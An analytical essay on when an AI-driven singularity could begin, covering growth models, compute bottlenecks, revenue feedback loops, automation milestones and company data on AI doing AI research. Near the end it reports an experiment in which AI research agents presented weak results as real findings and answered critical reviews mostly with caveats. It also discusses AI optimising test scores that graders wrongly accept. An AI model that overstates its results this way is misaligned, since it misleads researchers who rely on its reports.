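According to a preliminary draft, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These results depend heavily on how quickly automation advances. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) quotes 13 per cent growth in 2040 for the fastest scenario but predicts at least 30 per cent, because its author expects automation to come sooner.

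Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "the vast majority" of weak links must be automated for growth to speed up, though not all of them. He points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) concludes from Jones's essay that any effect on growth will be modest for some time, even if AI improves very quickly.

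Which tasks remain also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten, comforting a confused patient at night, and rewiring buildings. The first two could hold back the whole economy without slowing the search for better algorithms. Rewiring buildings is closer to something AI research needs, because somebody has to connect the computers.

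### Computing power as a weak link

AI researchers need computers both to test their ideas and to run the AI that helps them. Suppose an experiment takes three weeks of human work and one week of computer time. If AI makes the human work instant, each experiment still takes a week of computer time, so research goes four times as fast. It can go faster than that only if the laboratory gets more computing power or learns more from each experiment.

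Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how each laboratory's mix of computing power and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A strong shift towards computing suggests that a laboratory can easily substitute one for the other.

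In their first model, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so plenty of AI labour could make up for limited computing power. Their second model accounts for experiments getting more expensive as the leading AI systems grow. It counts how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its leading system, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

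If the elasticity is above 1, software alone could cause an explosion, provided that research doesn't get harder too quickly. If it is below 1 and the hardware is fixed, an explosion is possible only if better algorithms make further discoveries so much easier that a fixed human staff could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

The data can't show which model is right. They include only 27 data points, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The second model therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The first model's result is also uncertain, because its elasticity fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the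 price of computing differently.

AI might ease this bottleneck by choosing experiments better or by predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full size were just as informative, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. But a single such improvement would only raise the limit on research speed once. To keep research accelerating on fixed hardware, AI would have to go on finding ways to learn more from the same computing power.

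### Lossy improvement and growth spurts

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks bottlenecks like these will keep AI progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects friction to use up much of the benefit. He gives three sources of friction:

- **Narrow targets.** AI can improve a single test score, but good researchers have to balance many goals at once, and a model with a better score isn't always more useful.
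- **Too many similar agents.** A researcher may gain a lot from directing three or four AI agents, but few people could find useful work for 300 every day. Copies of similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions.
- **Limited resources.** People decide which expensive experiments get computing power, and Lambert doubts that companies will hand billions of dollars' worth of it to AI.

These are plausible reasons to expect less from 10,000 AI researchers than from 10,000 good human ones. But Lambert goes further and says that recursive self-improvement requires a loop that loses no efficiency. Fermi's uranium pile constantly lost neutrons, yet its chain reaction grew because k, which counts only the neutrons that remain, was above 1. Efficiency losses stop self-sustaining acceleration only if they bring the total elasticity down to 1 or below, and Lambert doesn't estimate how large they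 are.

Acceleration may also start and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which occur when AI is good at improving only part of the process. Suppose that training a model requires two steps, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45 per cent. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total by 49.5 per cent, and no improvement to that step can cut it by more than half.

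At first the improvements might feed back strongly enough to meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. But once the second step takes little effort, further progress on it matters less, and the acceleration stops unless AI learns to improve the first step too. A spurt can also end because there is little left to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

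Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect smaller gains in designing new kinds of model, where a fair test takes a lot of resources. A laboratory's research could therefore accelerate while AI works through the problems that are easy to check, then slow down when most of the remaining problems are hard to check. If the singularity starts when acceleration first becomes self-sustaining, a growth spurt that ended within a year would still count as a start.

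## Whether the laboratory or the economy has to speed up

People outside the laboratory might never notice such a spurt. AI research employs few people and accounts for a small part of the world's output, so it could go ten times as fast with no visible change in economic statistics. Customers would still have to get the better AI and reorganise their work around it. The economy could also speed up first. If businesses spent the next ten years learning to use today's AI, economic growth might rise well above its usual rate even if AI stopped improving.

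A usefulness definition therefore has to say whether AI must accelerate research or the economy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses Davidson's term "software-only singularity" for an explosion that comes from better AI software alone. It also cites a survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after high-level machine intelligence. That level is roughly what a surpassing definition requires, yet at least half of the researchers gave explosive growth a 20 per cent chance or less.

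### How fast the economy would have to grow

In Hanson's estimates, farming made the economy double about 280 times as fast as before, and industry made it double 60 times as fast as it had under farming. A third jump in that range would make it double every three weeks to three months. By this standard the singularity is a new era of growth, and an extra percentage point or two of annual growth wouldn't count.

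Christiano's test uses lower growth rates. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so a four-year doubling would leave little doubt that growth had sped up. But Christiano designed the test to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one, and it doesn't define when either begins. Anyone who dated the singularity from the start of a four-year doubling could confirm the date only when the doubling was complete.

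*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2021), looks for signs in American data that information technology is about to make growth accelerate. In its model, labour and information capital, such as computers, together produce all output. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, slow-growing labour eventually limits growth. If it is above 1, information capital makes up a growing share of inputs, and growth accelerates because the economy can always produce more of it.

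*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* gives an example with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant number of workers, and information capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Workers end up with a tiny share of income, but total income grows so fast that wages are rising by 200 per cent a year in year 80.

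The model gives six signs of an approaching singularity:

1. Productivity growth speeds up.
2. Capital's share of national income rises towards 100 per cent.
3. Capital goods get cheaper, relative to other things, at an increasing rate.
4. The amount of capital per unit of output rises very quickly.
5. Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital.
6. Wages grow extremely quickly.

A seventh test, concerning demand, is whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods that are getting cheaper fastest. If they do, those goods increasingly set the growth rate of the whole economy. From 1929 to 2012, American spending mostly shifted away from such goods, which slowed growth by at most about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

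According to Futurism, Nordhaus found the right conditions for a singularity in two of the seven tests. One was capital's share of income, which had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take twenty years. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about that point, almost the same rate as Christiano's four-year doubling. But productivity growth had slowed slightly, and capital goods weren't getting cheaper any faster than before.

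These figures end in 2013 and 2014, before companies spent heavily on modern AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the fifth sign may well be stronger now. But Nordhaus's test uses the value of information capital, which rises more slowly than its capacity when computing gets cheaper. Surveys of business executives still don't show the first sign, since most executives reported in 2026 that AI hadn't affected their firms' productivity.

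Nordhaus's tests are a reasonable way to judge whether the economy is accelerating, but they would give poor warning of a software-only singularity, which could be nearly over before capital's share of income changed.

### The loop through sales and investment

The economy also matters because it can speed up the laboratory. Besides the loop in which AI helps with research, Cunningham and colleagues describe a second one that works through money:

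1. Better AI raises output or revenue.
2. Companies spend some of the extra money on computing power and data.
3. The computing power and data make AI better, either directly through larger training runs or indirectly through more experiments and more AI researchers.

The output in the first step can be a whole country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. If it is a company's revenue, the loop can run without visibly affecting the wider economy, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is obviously already happening.

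The earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumed that the supply of computing power was fixed. When AI's earnings pay for the computers, computing power is no longer an outside input, and the condition gets easier to meet. Using s, m and h as before, let:

- y be the elasticity of output with respect to AI capability;
- t be the elasticity of AI capability with respect to training compute and data combined;
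- e be the elasticity of the speed of algorithmic improvement with respect to the computing power used for experiments and AI researchers.

If 1 per cent more output leads companies to add computing power and data 1 per cent faster, acceleration is self-sustaining when

mh/(1 − s) + yt + mye/(1 − s) > 1.

The first term is the research loop. In the earlier invented example, with s at 0.3, m at 0.8 and h at 0.5, it comes to 0.57, so research alone can't sustain the acceleration. If t is 1 and y and e are both 0.4, the other two terms add 0.40 and 0.18, and the total rises to 1.15. The laboratory would then accelerate with the same AI and staff, because its sales paid for more computers.

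The middle term doesn't involve research. A company could train a larger model, earn more from it, and spend the money on an even larger one. If yt alone were above 1, AI would improve faster and faster even if it never helped a researcher.

This loop is likely to be slower than the research loop, because data centres, power stations and chip factories take time to build. Spending more money doesn't always produce more computers, either. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

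A company's revenue also can't outgrow the economy for long. Suppose that spending on AI is 1 per cent of world output and triples every year, while output grows by 3 per cent a year. AI spending would exceed world output during the fifth year. Well before then, either AI would have to raise economic growth a great deal or spending on it would have to grow more slowly. An AI company can therefore accelerate on its own revenue for a few years, but after that it can keep accelerating only if the economy speeds up too.

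### A singularity within six years

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both loops in one growth model. The model is semi-endogenous, meaning that ideas get harder to find and steady growth requires ever more research effort. Its economy has several sectors, and research or automation in one can make research in the others more productive. Automation strengthens both these spillovers and the economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, or faster than exponential, if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

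A simplified example with two sectors, software and chips, shows why the links between sectors matter. Suppose that 1 per cent better software speeds up software progress by 0.8 per cent and chip progress by 0.5 per cent, while 1 per cent better chips speed up chip progress by 0.5 per cent and software progress by 0.3 per cent. Neither sector could keep accelerating alone, because its effect on itself is below 1, by 0.2 for software and 0.5 for chips. The two can keep accelerating together if the product of their effects on each other is greater than the product of these shortfalls. Here the first product is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the second is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so progress accelerates in both.

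World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains how to apply the condition to the real economy using only labour's current share of the economy, the rate at which research gets harder in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. Based on published estimates of how much progress research effort has produced, growth would become explosive once AI had automated 13 per cent of tasks in every sector. Automating research on computer hardware is especially effective, because returns to research have fallen much more slowly there than in other sectors.

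Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and only 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. In this kind of model, a singularity is the date on which growth becomes infinite. Someone who uses a research criterion might say the singularity began when software research was automated, up to six years earlier.

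The economy could look fairly normal for most of that time. Suppose growth starts at 3 per cent a year and rises in inverse proportion to the time left before it becomes infinite. After three of the six years, growth would be 6 per cent. After five it would be 18 per cent, but output would be only 38 per cent higher than at the start, so nearly all of the change would come in the final year.

The simple condition behind the 13 per cent figure leaves out weak links, so the figure doesn't necessarily contradict Jones's view that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Davidson and colleagues considered weak links separately and found that growth still explodes if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. So 13 per cent is better understood as a stage that automation passes through than as a level at which it could safely stop.

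Two other objections concern the number of AI researchers and the time each cycle takes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that growth models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. That is implausible for the enormous numbers automation would provide, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into separate tasks and combine the results. If a project has ten steps that each take a week and depend on the one before, it takes ten weeks whether the laboratory has a thousand AI researchers or a billion. Epoch AI still considers a technological explosion probable once AI automates research, but it might come later than the usual models predict.

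The other objection is that, according to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, infinite growth requires the time needed to go round the loop to approach zero. It is hard to see how it could when the loop includes building chip factories. The six years are therefore best read as an estimate of how soon growth might become extremely fast, before delays or physical limits slowed it.

### Narrow skills and broad ones

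All of these models assume, perhaps wrongly, that better AI research eventually produces AI that is more useto everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. The research loop needs only the narrow ones, so an AI could keep getting better at making models train faster while its ability to run a warehouse or negotiate a contract hardly changed.

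Their condition for broad capabilities has an extra term, which they call a superelasticity. It is the percentage change in the elasticity of broad capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Suppose the research loop has a total elasticity of 1.1, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. If the superelasticity is −0.2, the total for broad capabilities is 0.9, so they keep improving but at a falling rate. The acceleration in the laboratory may then never have a noticeable effect on the economy.

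The superelasticity might be negative because broad skills need data that companies don't have. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI built with existing methods might surpass people at improving algorithms but still fall short in practical work.

Cunningham and colleagues admit that the division is too simple. They think a narrow acceleration would probably cover most tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, which matter to the economy. It could solve famous mathematical problems and produce new materials through computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stayed slow. Narrow progress might also lead to broad progress. An AI optimizing only for its test scores might find a way for models to learn from a few examples while in use, which would help them with almost any job.

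### Research cut off from real use

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that a laboratory can't produce broad superintelligence by itself. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves in an isolated data centre to raise their scores on the laboratory's own tests without getting much better at anything outside the laboratory.

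He starts from the claim that AI gets good at the tasks it can practise. Programming is a special case because the internet is full of programs, which are the work itself. For most other jobs, the available text only describes the work or gives advice about it. An AI trained on that text can write persuasive strategy tips for the card game Dominion and still play it badly. Algorithms that learn from fewer examples don't solve this problem if there are no examples.

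Laboratories could try to simulate the missing experience, but they would need a way to tell whether the practice had worked. Reed cites evidence that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular programming test. He also thinks that some information, such as how customers will react to a new product, doesn't exist until the product reaches the market, so even a very intelligent simulator couldn't supply it.

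The most serious objection is that the isolated AI might invent a superhuman method of learning and then pick up everything else within days of leaving the data centre. Reed doubts that researchers could recognise the best learning method without testing it on a realistic range of problems. His concern is fair, but it is the weakest part of his case. Researchers can compare learning methods on unfamiliar games, old scientific data and artificial problems. A method that did well on all of them might also do well at ordinary jobs, and Reed doesn't show that it would fail.

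Even if Reed is right, AI research could still accelerate, since programming is the exception in his argument. He denies that this acceleration would quickly spread to everything else. Real AI companies also have customers, and can learn from how those customers use their products if the customers agree to share that information. On Reed's view, the wider economy supplies AI research with both problems and money, so slow adoption by businesses would delay AI's progress as well as its effects.

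### Which comes first?

Forethought's researchers expect AI research to speed up before the wider economy does. Eth and Davidson think the first AI able to do all AI development might lead to far better systems within months. The economy could hardly reorganise in that time.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that an explosion in AI capabilities might lead to one in technology generally, and then one in industry. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. If AI now did 1 per cent as much research as people, and its contribution grew 25-fold a year, it would do a quarter as much as people after one year and more than six times as much after two. They conclude that AI would probably bring a century's worth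 of technological progress in less than ten years.

They expect this progress to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, because researchers can do much of the work by reasoning or simulation. Drug development and particle physics would speed up less, because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. Political institutions would hardly speed up at all, though they would have less time to respond to crises. For example, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if the last century had happened ten times as fast.

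Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, predicted instead that the economic transformation would be well under way by the time AI had fully automated research. They expected most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy. A researcher's job involves many different skills, so AI that could do all of it could probably do many other jobs too, and would already have taken over the more routine ones.

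The two sides disagree mainly about how broad a range of skills research requires. If AI research consists largely of writing programs and running experiments whose results are easy to check, AI could master it while remaining poor at most other work. But it might depend on judgement, long-term planning and cooperation with colleagues, which AI would also need in an ordinary office. The answer may differ for other sciences, since an AI that can improve training software still can't run a biology laboratory.

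The order also depends on what AI companies choose to build. Reed notes that the industry has concentrated on programming and AI research in recent years, partly because companies hope that automating research will give them everything else. That focus makes the laboratory more likely to speed up first than if companies put the same effort into accounting or customer service, though it doesn't make automated research any more likely to give them everything else.

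The model by Davidson and colleagues falls between the two stories. In their simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of tasks in the other sectors. A little automation across a large economy can contribute a lot to the feedback, so even a laboratory-first singularity might depend partly on changes outside the laboratory.

### Adoption, productivity and revenue

The economic data of 2026 measure different steps of the second loop, which are easy to confuse. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, which shows how widely AI has spread. This is a poor guide to output, because a firm that occasionally drafts an email with AI counts the same as one that has rebuilt its entire operation around it.

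Surveys of executives come closer to measuring y, the effect of better AI on output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ivan Yotzov and others asked more than 5,000 executives about AI's effects. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. That productivity gain is about half a percentage point a year, far below the 19 per cent growth in Christiano's test.

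Executives may not know how much their staff gain from AI, and three years is a long time to average over when the technology is changing quickly. Output statistics also miss some of the benefit. A study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn. But AI companies can't use that extra benefit to buy computers unless somebody pays for it.

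AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and faster at some companies, including Anthropic. This is strong evidence that customers find better AI more valuable, and so that the loop is working within companies, where better AI brings in money that can fund further improvements. It is weaker evidence about the economy, since a customer who cancels one software subscription to pay for another adds to an AI company's revenue without necessarily producing anything more.

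Revenue doesn't fully explain the growth in computing power, either. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money AI laboratories spend comes from outside investors, who provide it because of what they expect AI to earn later. This funding lets the loop run faster than current sales would allow. If investors lost confidence, spending on computers could fall even while revenue was rising.

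## How much AI can do without people

Revenue and spending measure how fast AI companies are growing, but not how much their research still depends on people. Several writers have tried to describe that dependence by imagining that the people disappear. By their tests, the singularity could be said to begin when AI can carry on its own development without people to some stated degree, whether or not it matches people at everything.

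### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed three milestones in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. An industry reaches adequacy once machines can produce at least some output without people. It reaches parity once losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy once removing the people would raise output.

No major industry has reached even adequacy. Farmers have far more machinery than a thousand years ago, but if nobody could do farm work, the tractors would stand idle and everyone would starve. Chess has passed supremacy. A person with a chess program can still draw against another program by playing every move their own program suggests, but involving the person adds expense without improving the play.

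Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. She thinks AI research probably hasn't reached the adequacy milestone. She expects that if teams of AI agents replaced every researcher and engineer, the agents would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she isn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years.

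Adequacy could also pass unnoticed, which is a serious drawback in using it to date the singularity. No company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it, so nobody would run the experiment that would show AI had reached the milestone.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, and she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it already has. Parity might take another couple of years. She thinks supremacy would follow within a year of parity, because the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. On these guesses, defining the start of the singularity by supremacy instead of adequacy makes it about three years later.

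Cotra expects AI to automate production after research. The AI that emerges from automated research would, she expects, learn new skills from much less data, so automating production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. Of her milestones, supremacy in production is the closest to a definition based on surpassing humans. She thinks it would imply that people were worse than useless at almost any physical goal whose success an outsider could check, from mining ore to launching a spacecraft.

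Cotra had earlier used a numerical test for "full automation of AI R&D" (research and development). The test is met if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 per cent. She calls the number pretty arbitrary and puts the threshold somewhat beyond parity. She also warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

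### Which people?

If a company fires its technical staff, everyone else is still at work, including the people who run its power supply. In another essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described a much stricter test, in which every person on Earth suddenly dies. AI is self-sufficient if it could then keep making copies of itself indefinitely. It would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn the quartz into chips and find new materials when the old ones ran out. Early in 2026, she thought AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

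The journalist Timothy B. Lee sees less than a 10 per cent chance that AI will stop needing humans within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty years. Much of his disagreement with Cotra, which they explain in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, concerns robots. Lee points to a small delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about it six years earlier, but still hasn't. He expects the step from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines to take ten to twenty years. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, and that better AI would fix the software.

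They also disagree about a weaker test, in which a few people remain and AI directs them through earpieces. Cotra suggests thousands might be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs robots can't finish are scattered across mines, forests and telephone poles worldwide. He adds that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, since much of what those workers know isn't written down.

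AI research could therefore pass supremacy while AI production was still below adequacy. Saying that AI can develop "without people" is unclear unless one specifies whether this means people in research, people in production, or both.

### Why the losses needn't add up to 100 per cent

People and machines usually produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. A laboratory that would lose 90 per cent of its output without AI would therefore usually lose more than 10 per cent without its people. In Cotra's farming example, removing the people cuts output by 100 per cent, and removing the machines would probably cut it by well over 90 per cent.

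Let Y be the output of people and machines together, P the output of people alone, and M the output of machines alone. Removing the people loses a share 1 − M/Y, and removing the machines loses 1 − P/Y. The total is

2 − (P + M)/Y,

which equals 1 only if P and M add up to Y. The total is higher when people and machines need each other. It is lower when they duplicate each other's work. If either could produce 80 per cent of the joint output alone, each loss would be 20 per cent and the total only 40 per cent.

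Suppose a laboratory produces 100 units of research a year. Without AI it would produce 10, a loss of 90 per cent, and without people it would produce 40, a loss of 60 per cent. People alone and AI alone therefore account for 50 units, and the other 50 exist only because they work together.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the "crossover" as the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than other people's. Whether the laboratory has reached it depends on who gets credit for the joint units. If people get credit for all of them, they are credited with 60 of the 100 units, and the laboratory hasn't reached the crossover. If AI gets the credit, it has 90. An equal split gives AI 65, and it always puts the crossover at parity, because AI then gets more than half of the total whenever it could produce more alone than people could.

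### The companies' milestones

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes full automation as AI "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Favaro and Clark say that AI can't do this yet and may never be able to. Their definition sets no minimum speed, so AI that took ten years to build a successor on its own would qualify.

OpenAI's first milestone is a "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached this milestone by its own measurements. Its second milestone is an "automated AI researcher", which it aims to have by March 2028. This system would still work under human supervision but, according to Fortune (2026),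 could set its own research questions.

The table applies all these tests to the invented laboratory.

| Test | Can flawed AI pass? | The invented laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Yes, even if it is very poor | Passes, since 40% of output remains without people |
| Parity | Yes, and people may still be better at many important tasks | Passes, since losing AI costs 90% and losing people 60% |
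| Crossover | Yes | Depends on who gets credit for joint work |
| Slowdown under 25% | Yes, if people would add less than a third to what AI does alone | Fails, since the slowdown is 60% |
| Supremacy | Yes, if people can't usefully correct the flaws | Fails, since removing people lowers output |
| Successor built without people | Yes, but it can't lack any essential skill | Passes if the AI's 40 units include a finished successor |
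| Research intern | Yes, since people direct it | Almost certainly passes |
| Automated AI researcher | Yes, since people supervise it | Probably passes, since AI working alone has to choose its own questions |

None of the tests requires perfect AI. Even supremacy allows mistakes, as long as keeping people to catch them costs more than it saves. The laboratory passes at least two of Cotra's tests, although its AI would produce less than half as much without human help. The laboratory also produces ten times as much with AI as without, so it passes any test based on a doubling of speed.

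The results could depend on how long the people stay away. AI might spend the first month finishing experiments that people had planned and then run out of good ideas. A laboratory that kept 40 per cent of its output for a month might produce nothing after a year, and would then fail even the test of adequacy.

Forecasts of full automation differ partly because forecasters have different events in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the same date at a bit below 30 per cent, up from about 15. An AI that trained its successor from a plan written by people would still be a long way from doing all the research.

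### What "leads" means

No AI company has tested how its research would go without its researchers, so the available evidence mostly describes how people and AI divide the work. To make such descriptions more precise, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research. O\*NET is a database of American jobs, and its closest entry to AI research includes tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computers. Epoch AI's list is much more specific, with one group of tasks covering watching training runs, catching problems and getting the runs back on course.

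Epoch AI rates the automation of each task from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

Anthropic used this scale to rate its own research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, so humans still closely directed most of the work. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. These are the company's own figures, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor key metrics.

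The rise since February is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in how Anthropic works. But the 26 per cent can't be read as the share of research that would continue without people. A task is rated level 4 whether the supervisor has to save the work every day or approves everything unchanged, so removing the supervisor could ruin the work or barely affect it.

Averaging ratings over a list of tasks has a similar problem. Suppose a project has ten essential tasks, and AI does nine of them at level 5 and can't do the tenth at all. The average rating is 4.5, but the project would produce nothing without people. Epoch AI also warns that its ratings are subjective and that AI might not need to do every task on the list. For example, people write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems might share results in some other way.

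Other evidence on whether AI can replace people has been limited. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that its model Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models.

### Who writes the code

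Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The true share may be higher, since Anthropic can't trace every line and some of the remainder came from other automatic tools. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure for his company in April.

These figures measure who wrote the code, not whether people and AI could have done the work without each other. A compiler writes all of a program's machine instructions but produces nothing without a programmer. An engineer who tells Claude what to build and checks the result may write none of the code and still be essential. This is why Anthropic can report that Claude writes over 80 per cent of the company's code but leads only 26 per cent of its research.

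In OpenAI's data covering six months in 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI system sorted the tasks by difficulty and outcome, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

A research project is a long series of such tasks. If each task had an even chance of needing help, a ten-task project would finish without help only once in 1,024 attempts. This figure may understate what AI can do alone, because researchers sometimes step in to save time when the AI would have recovered by itself, or overstate it, because a person chose each task. OpenAI says that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what its agents write, and that people decide which research to pursue and which results to believe.

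Researchers now need other people less for some kinds of help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions where researchers could get help with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

### Problems with a score and problems without one

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI could do research without people. The research questions came from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the AI couldn't look up the answers. An agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The original researchers then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

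The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas close to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, concluded that they were wrong, and presented the weak results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course.

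The agents had been told to get other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and none recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with time to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of time or money doesn't explain the result.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that one model or its tools caused the failures.

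Two questions are too few to estimate how often such agents would succeed. If one attempt in twenty produced a good paper, two attempts would both fail 90 per cent of the time. A company could run thousands of attempts, so even that success rate might be enough for adequacy. But without people, AI would have to recognise the good papers among the bad ones, and one of the agents' main failings was poor judgement about what was worth publishing.

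AI does much better when a problem comes with a score. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

In a more ambitious experiment, Anthropic asked AI agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method didn't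 transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It deliberately chose 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended acted as judge, and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. But for 127 other moments, when the researcher had done well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

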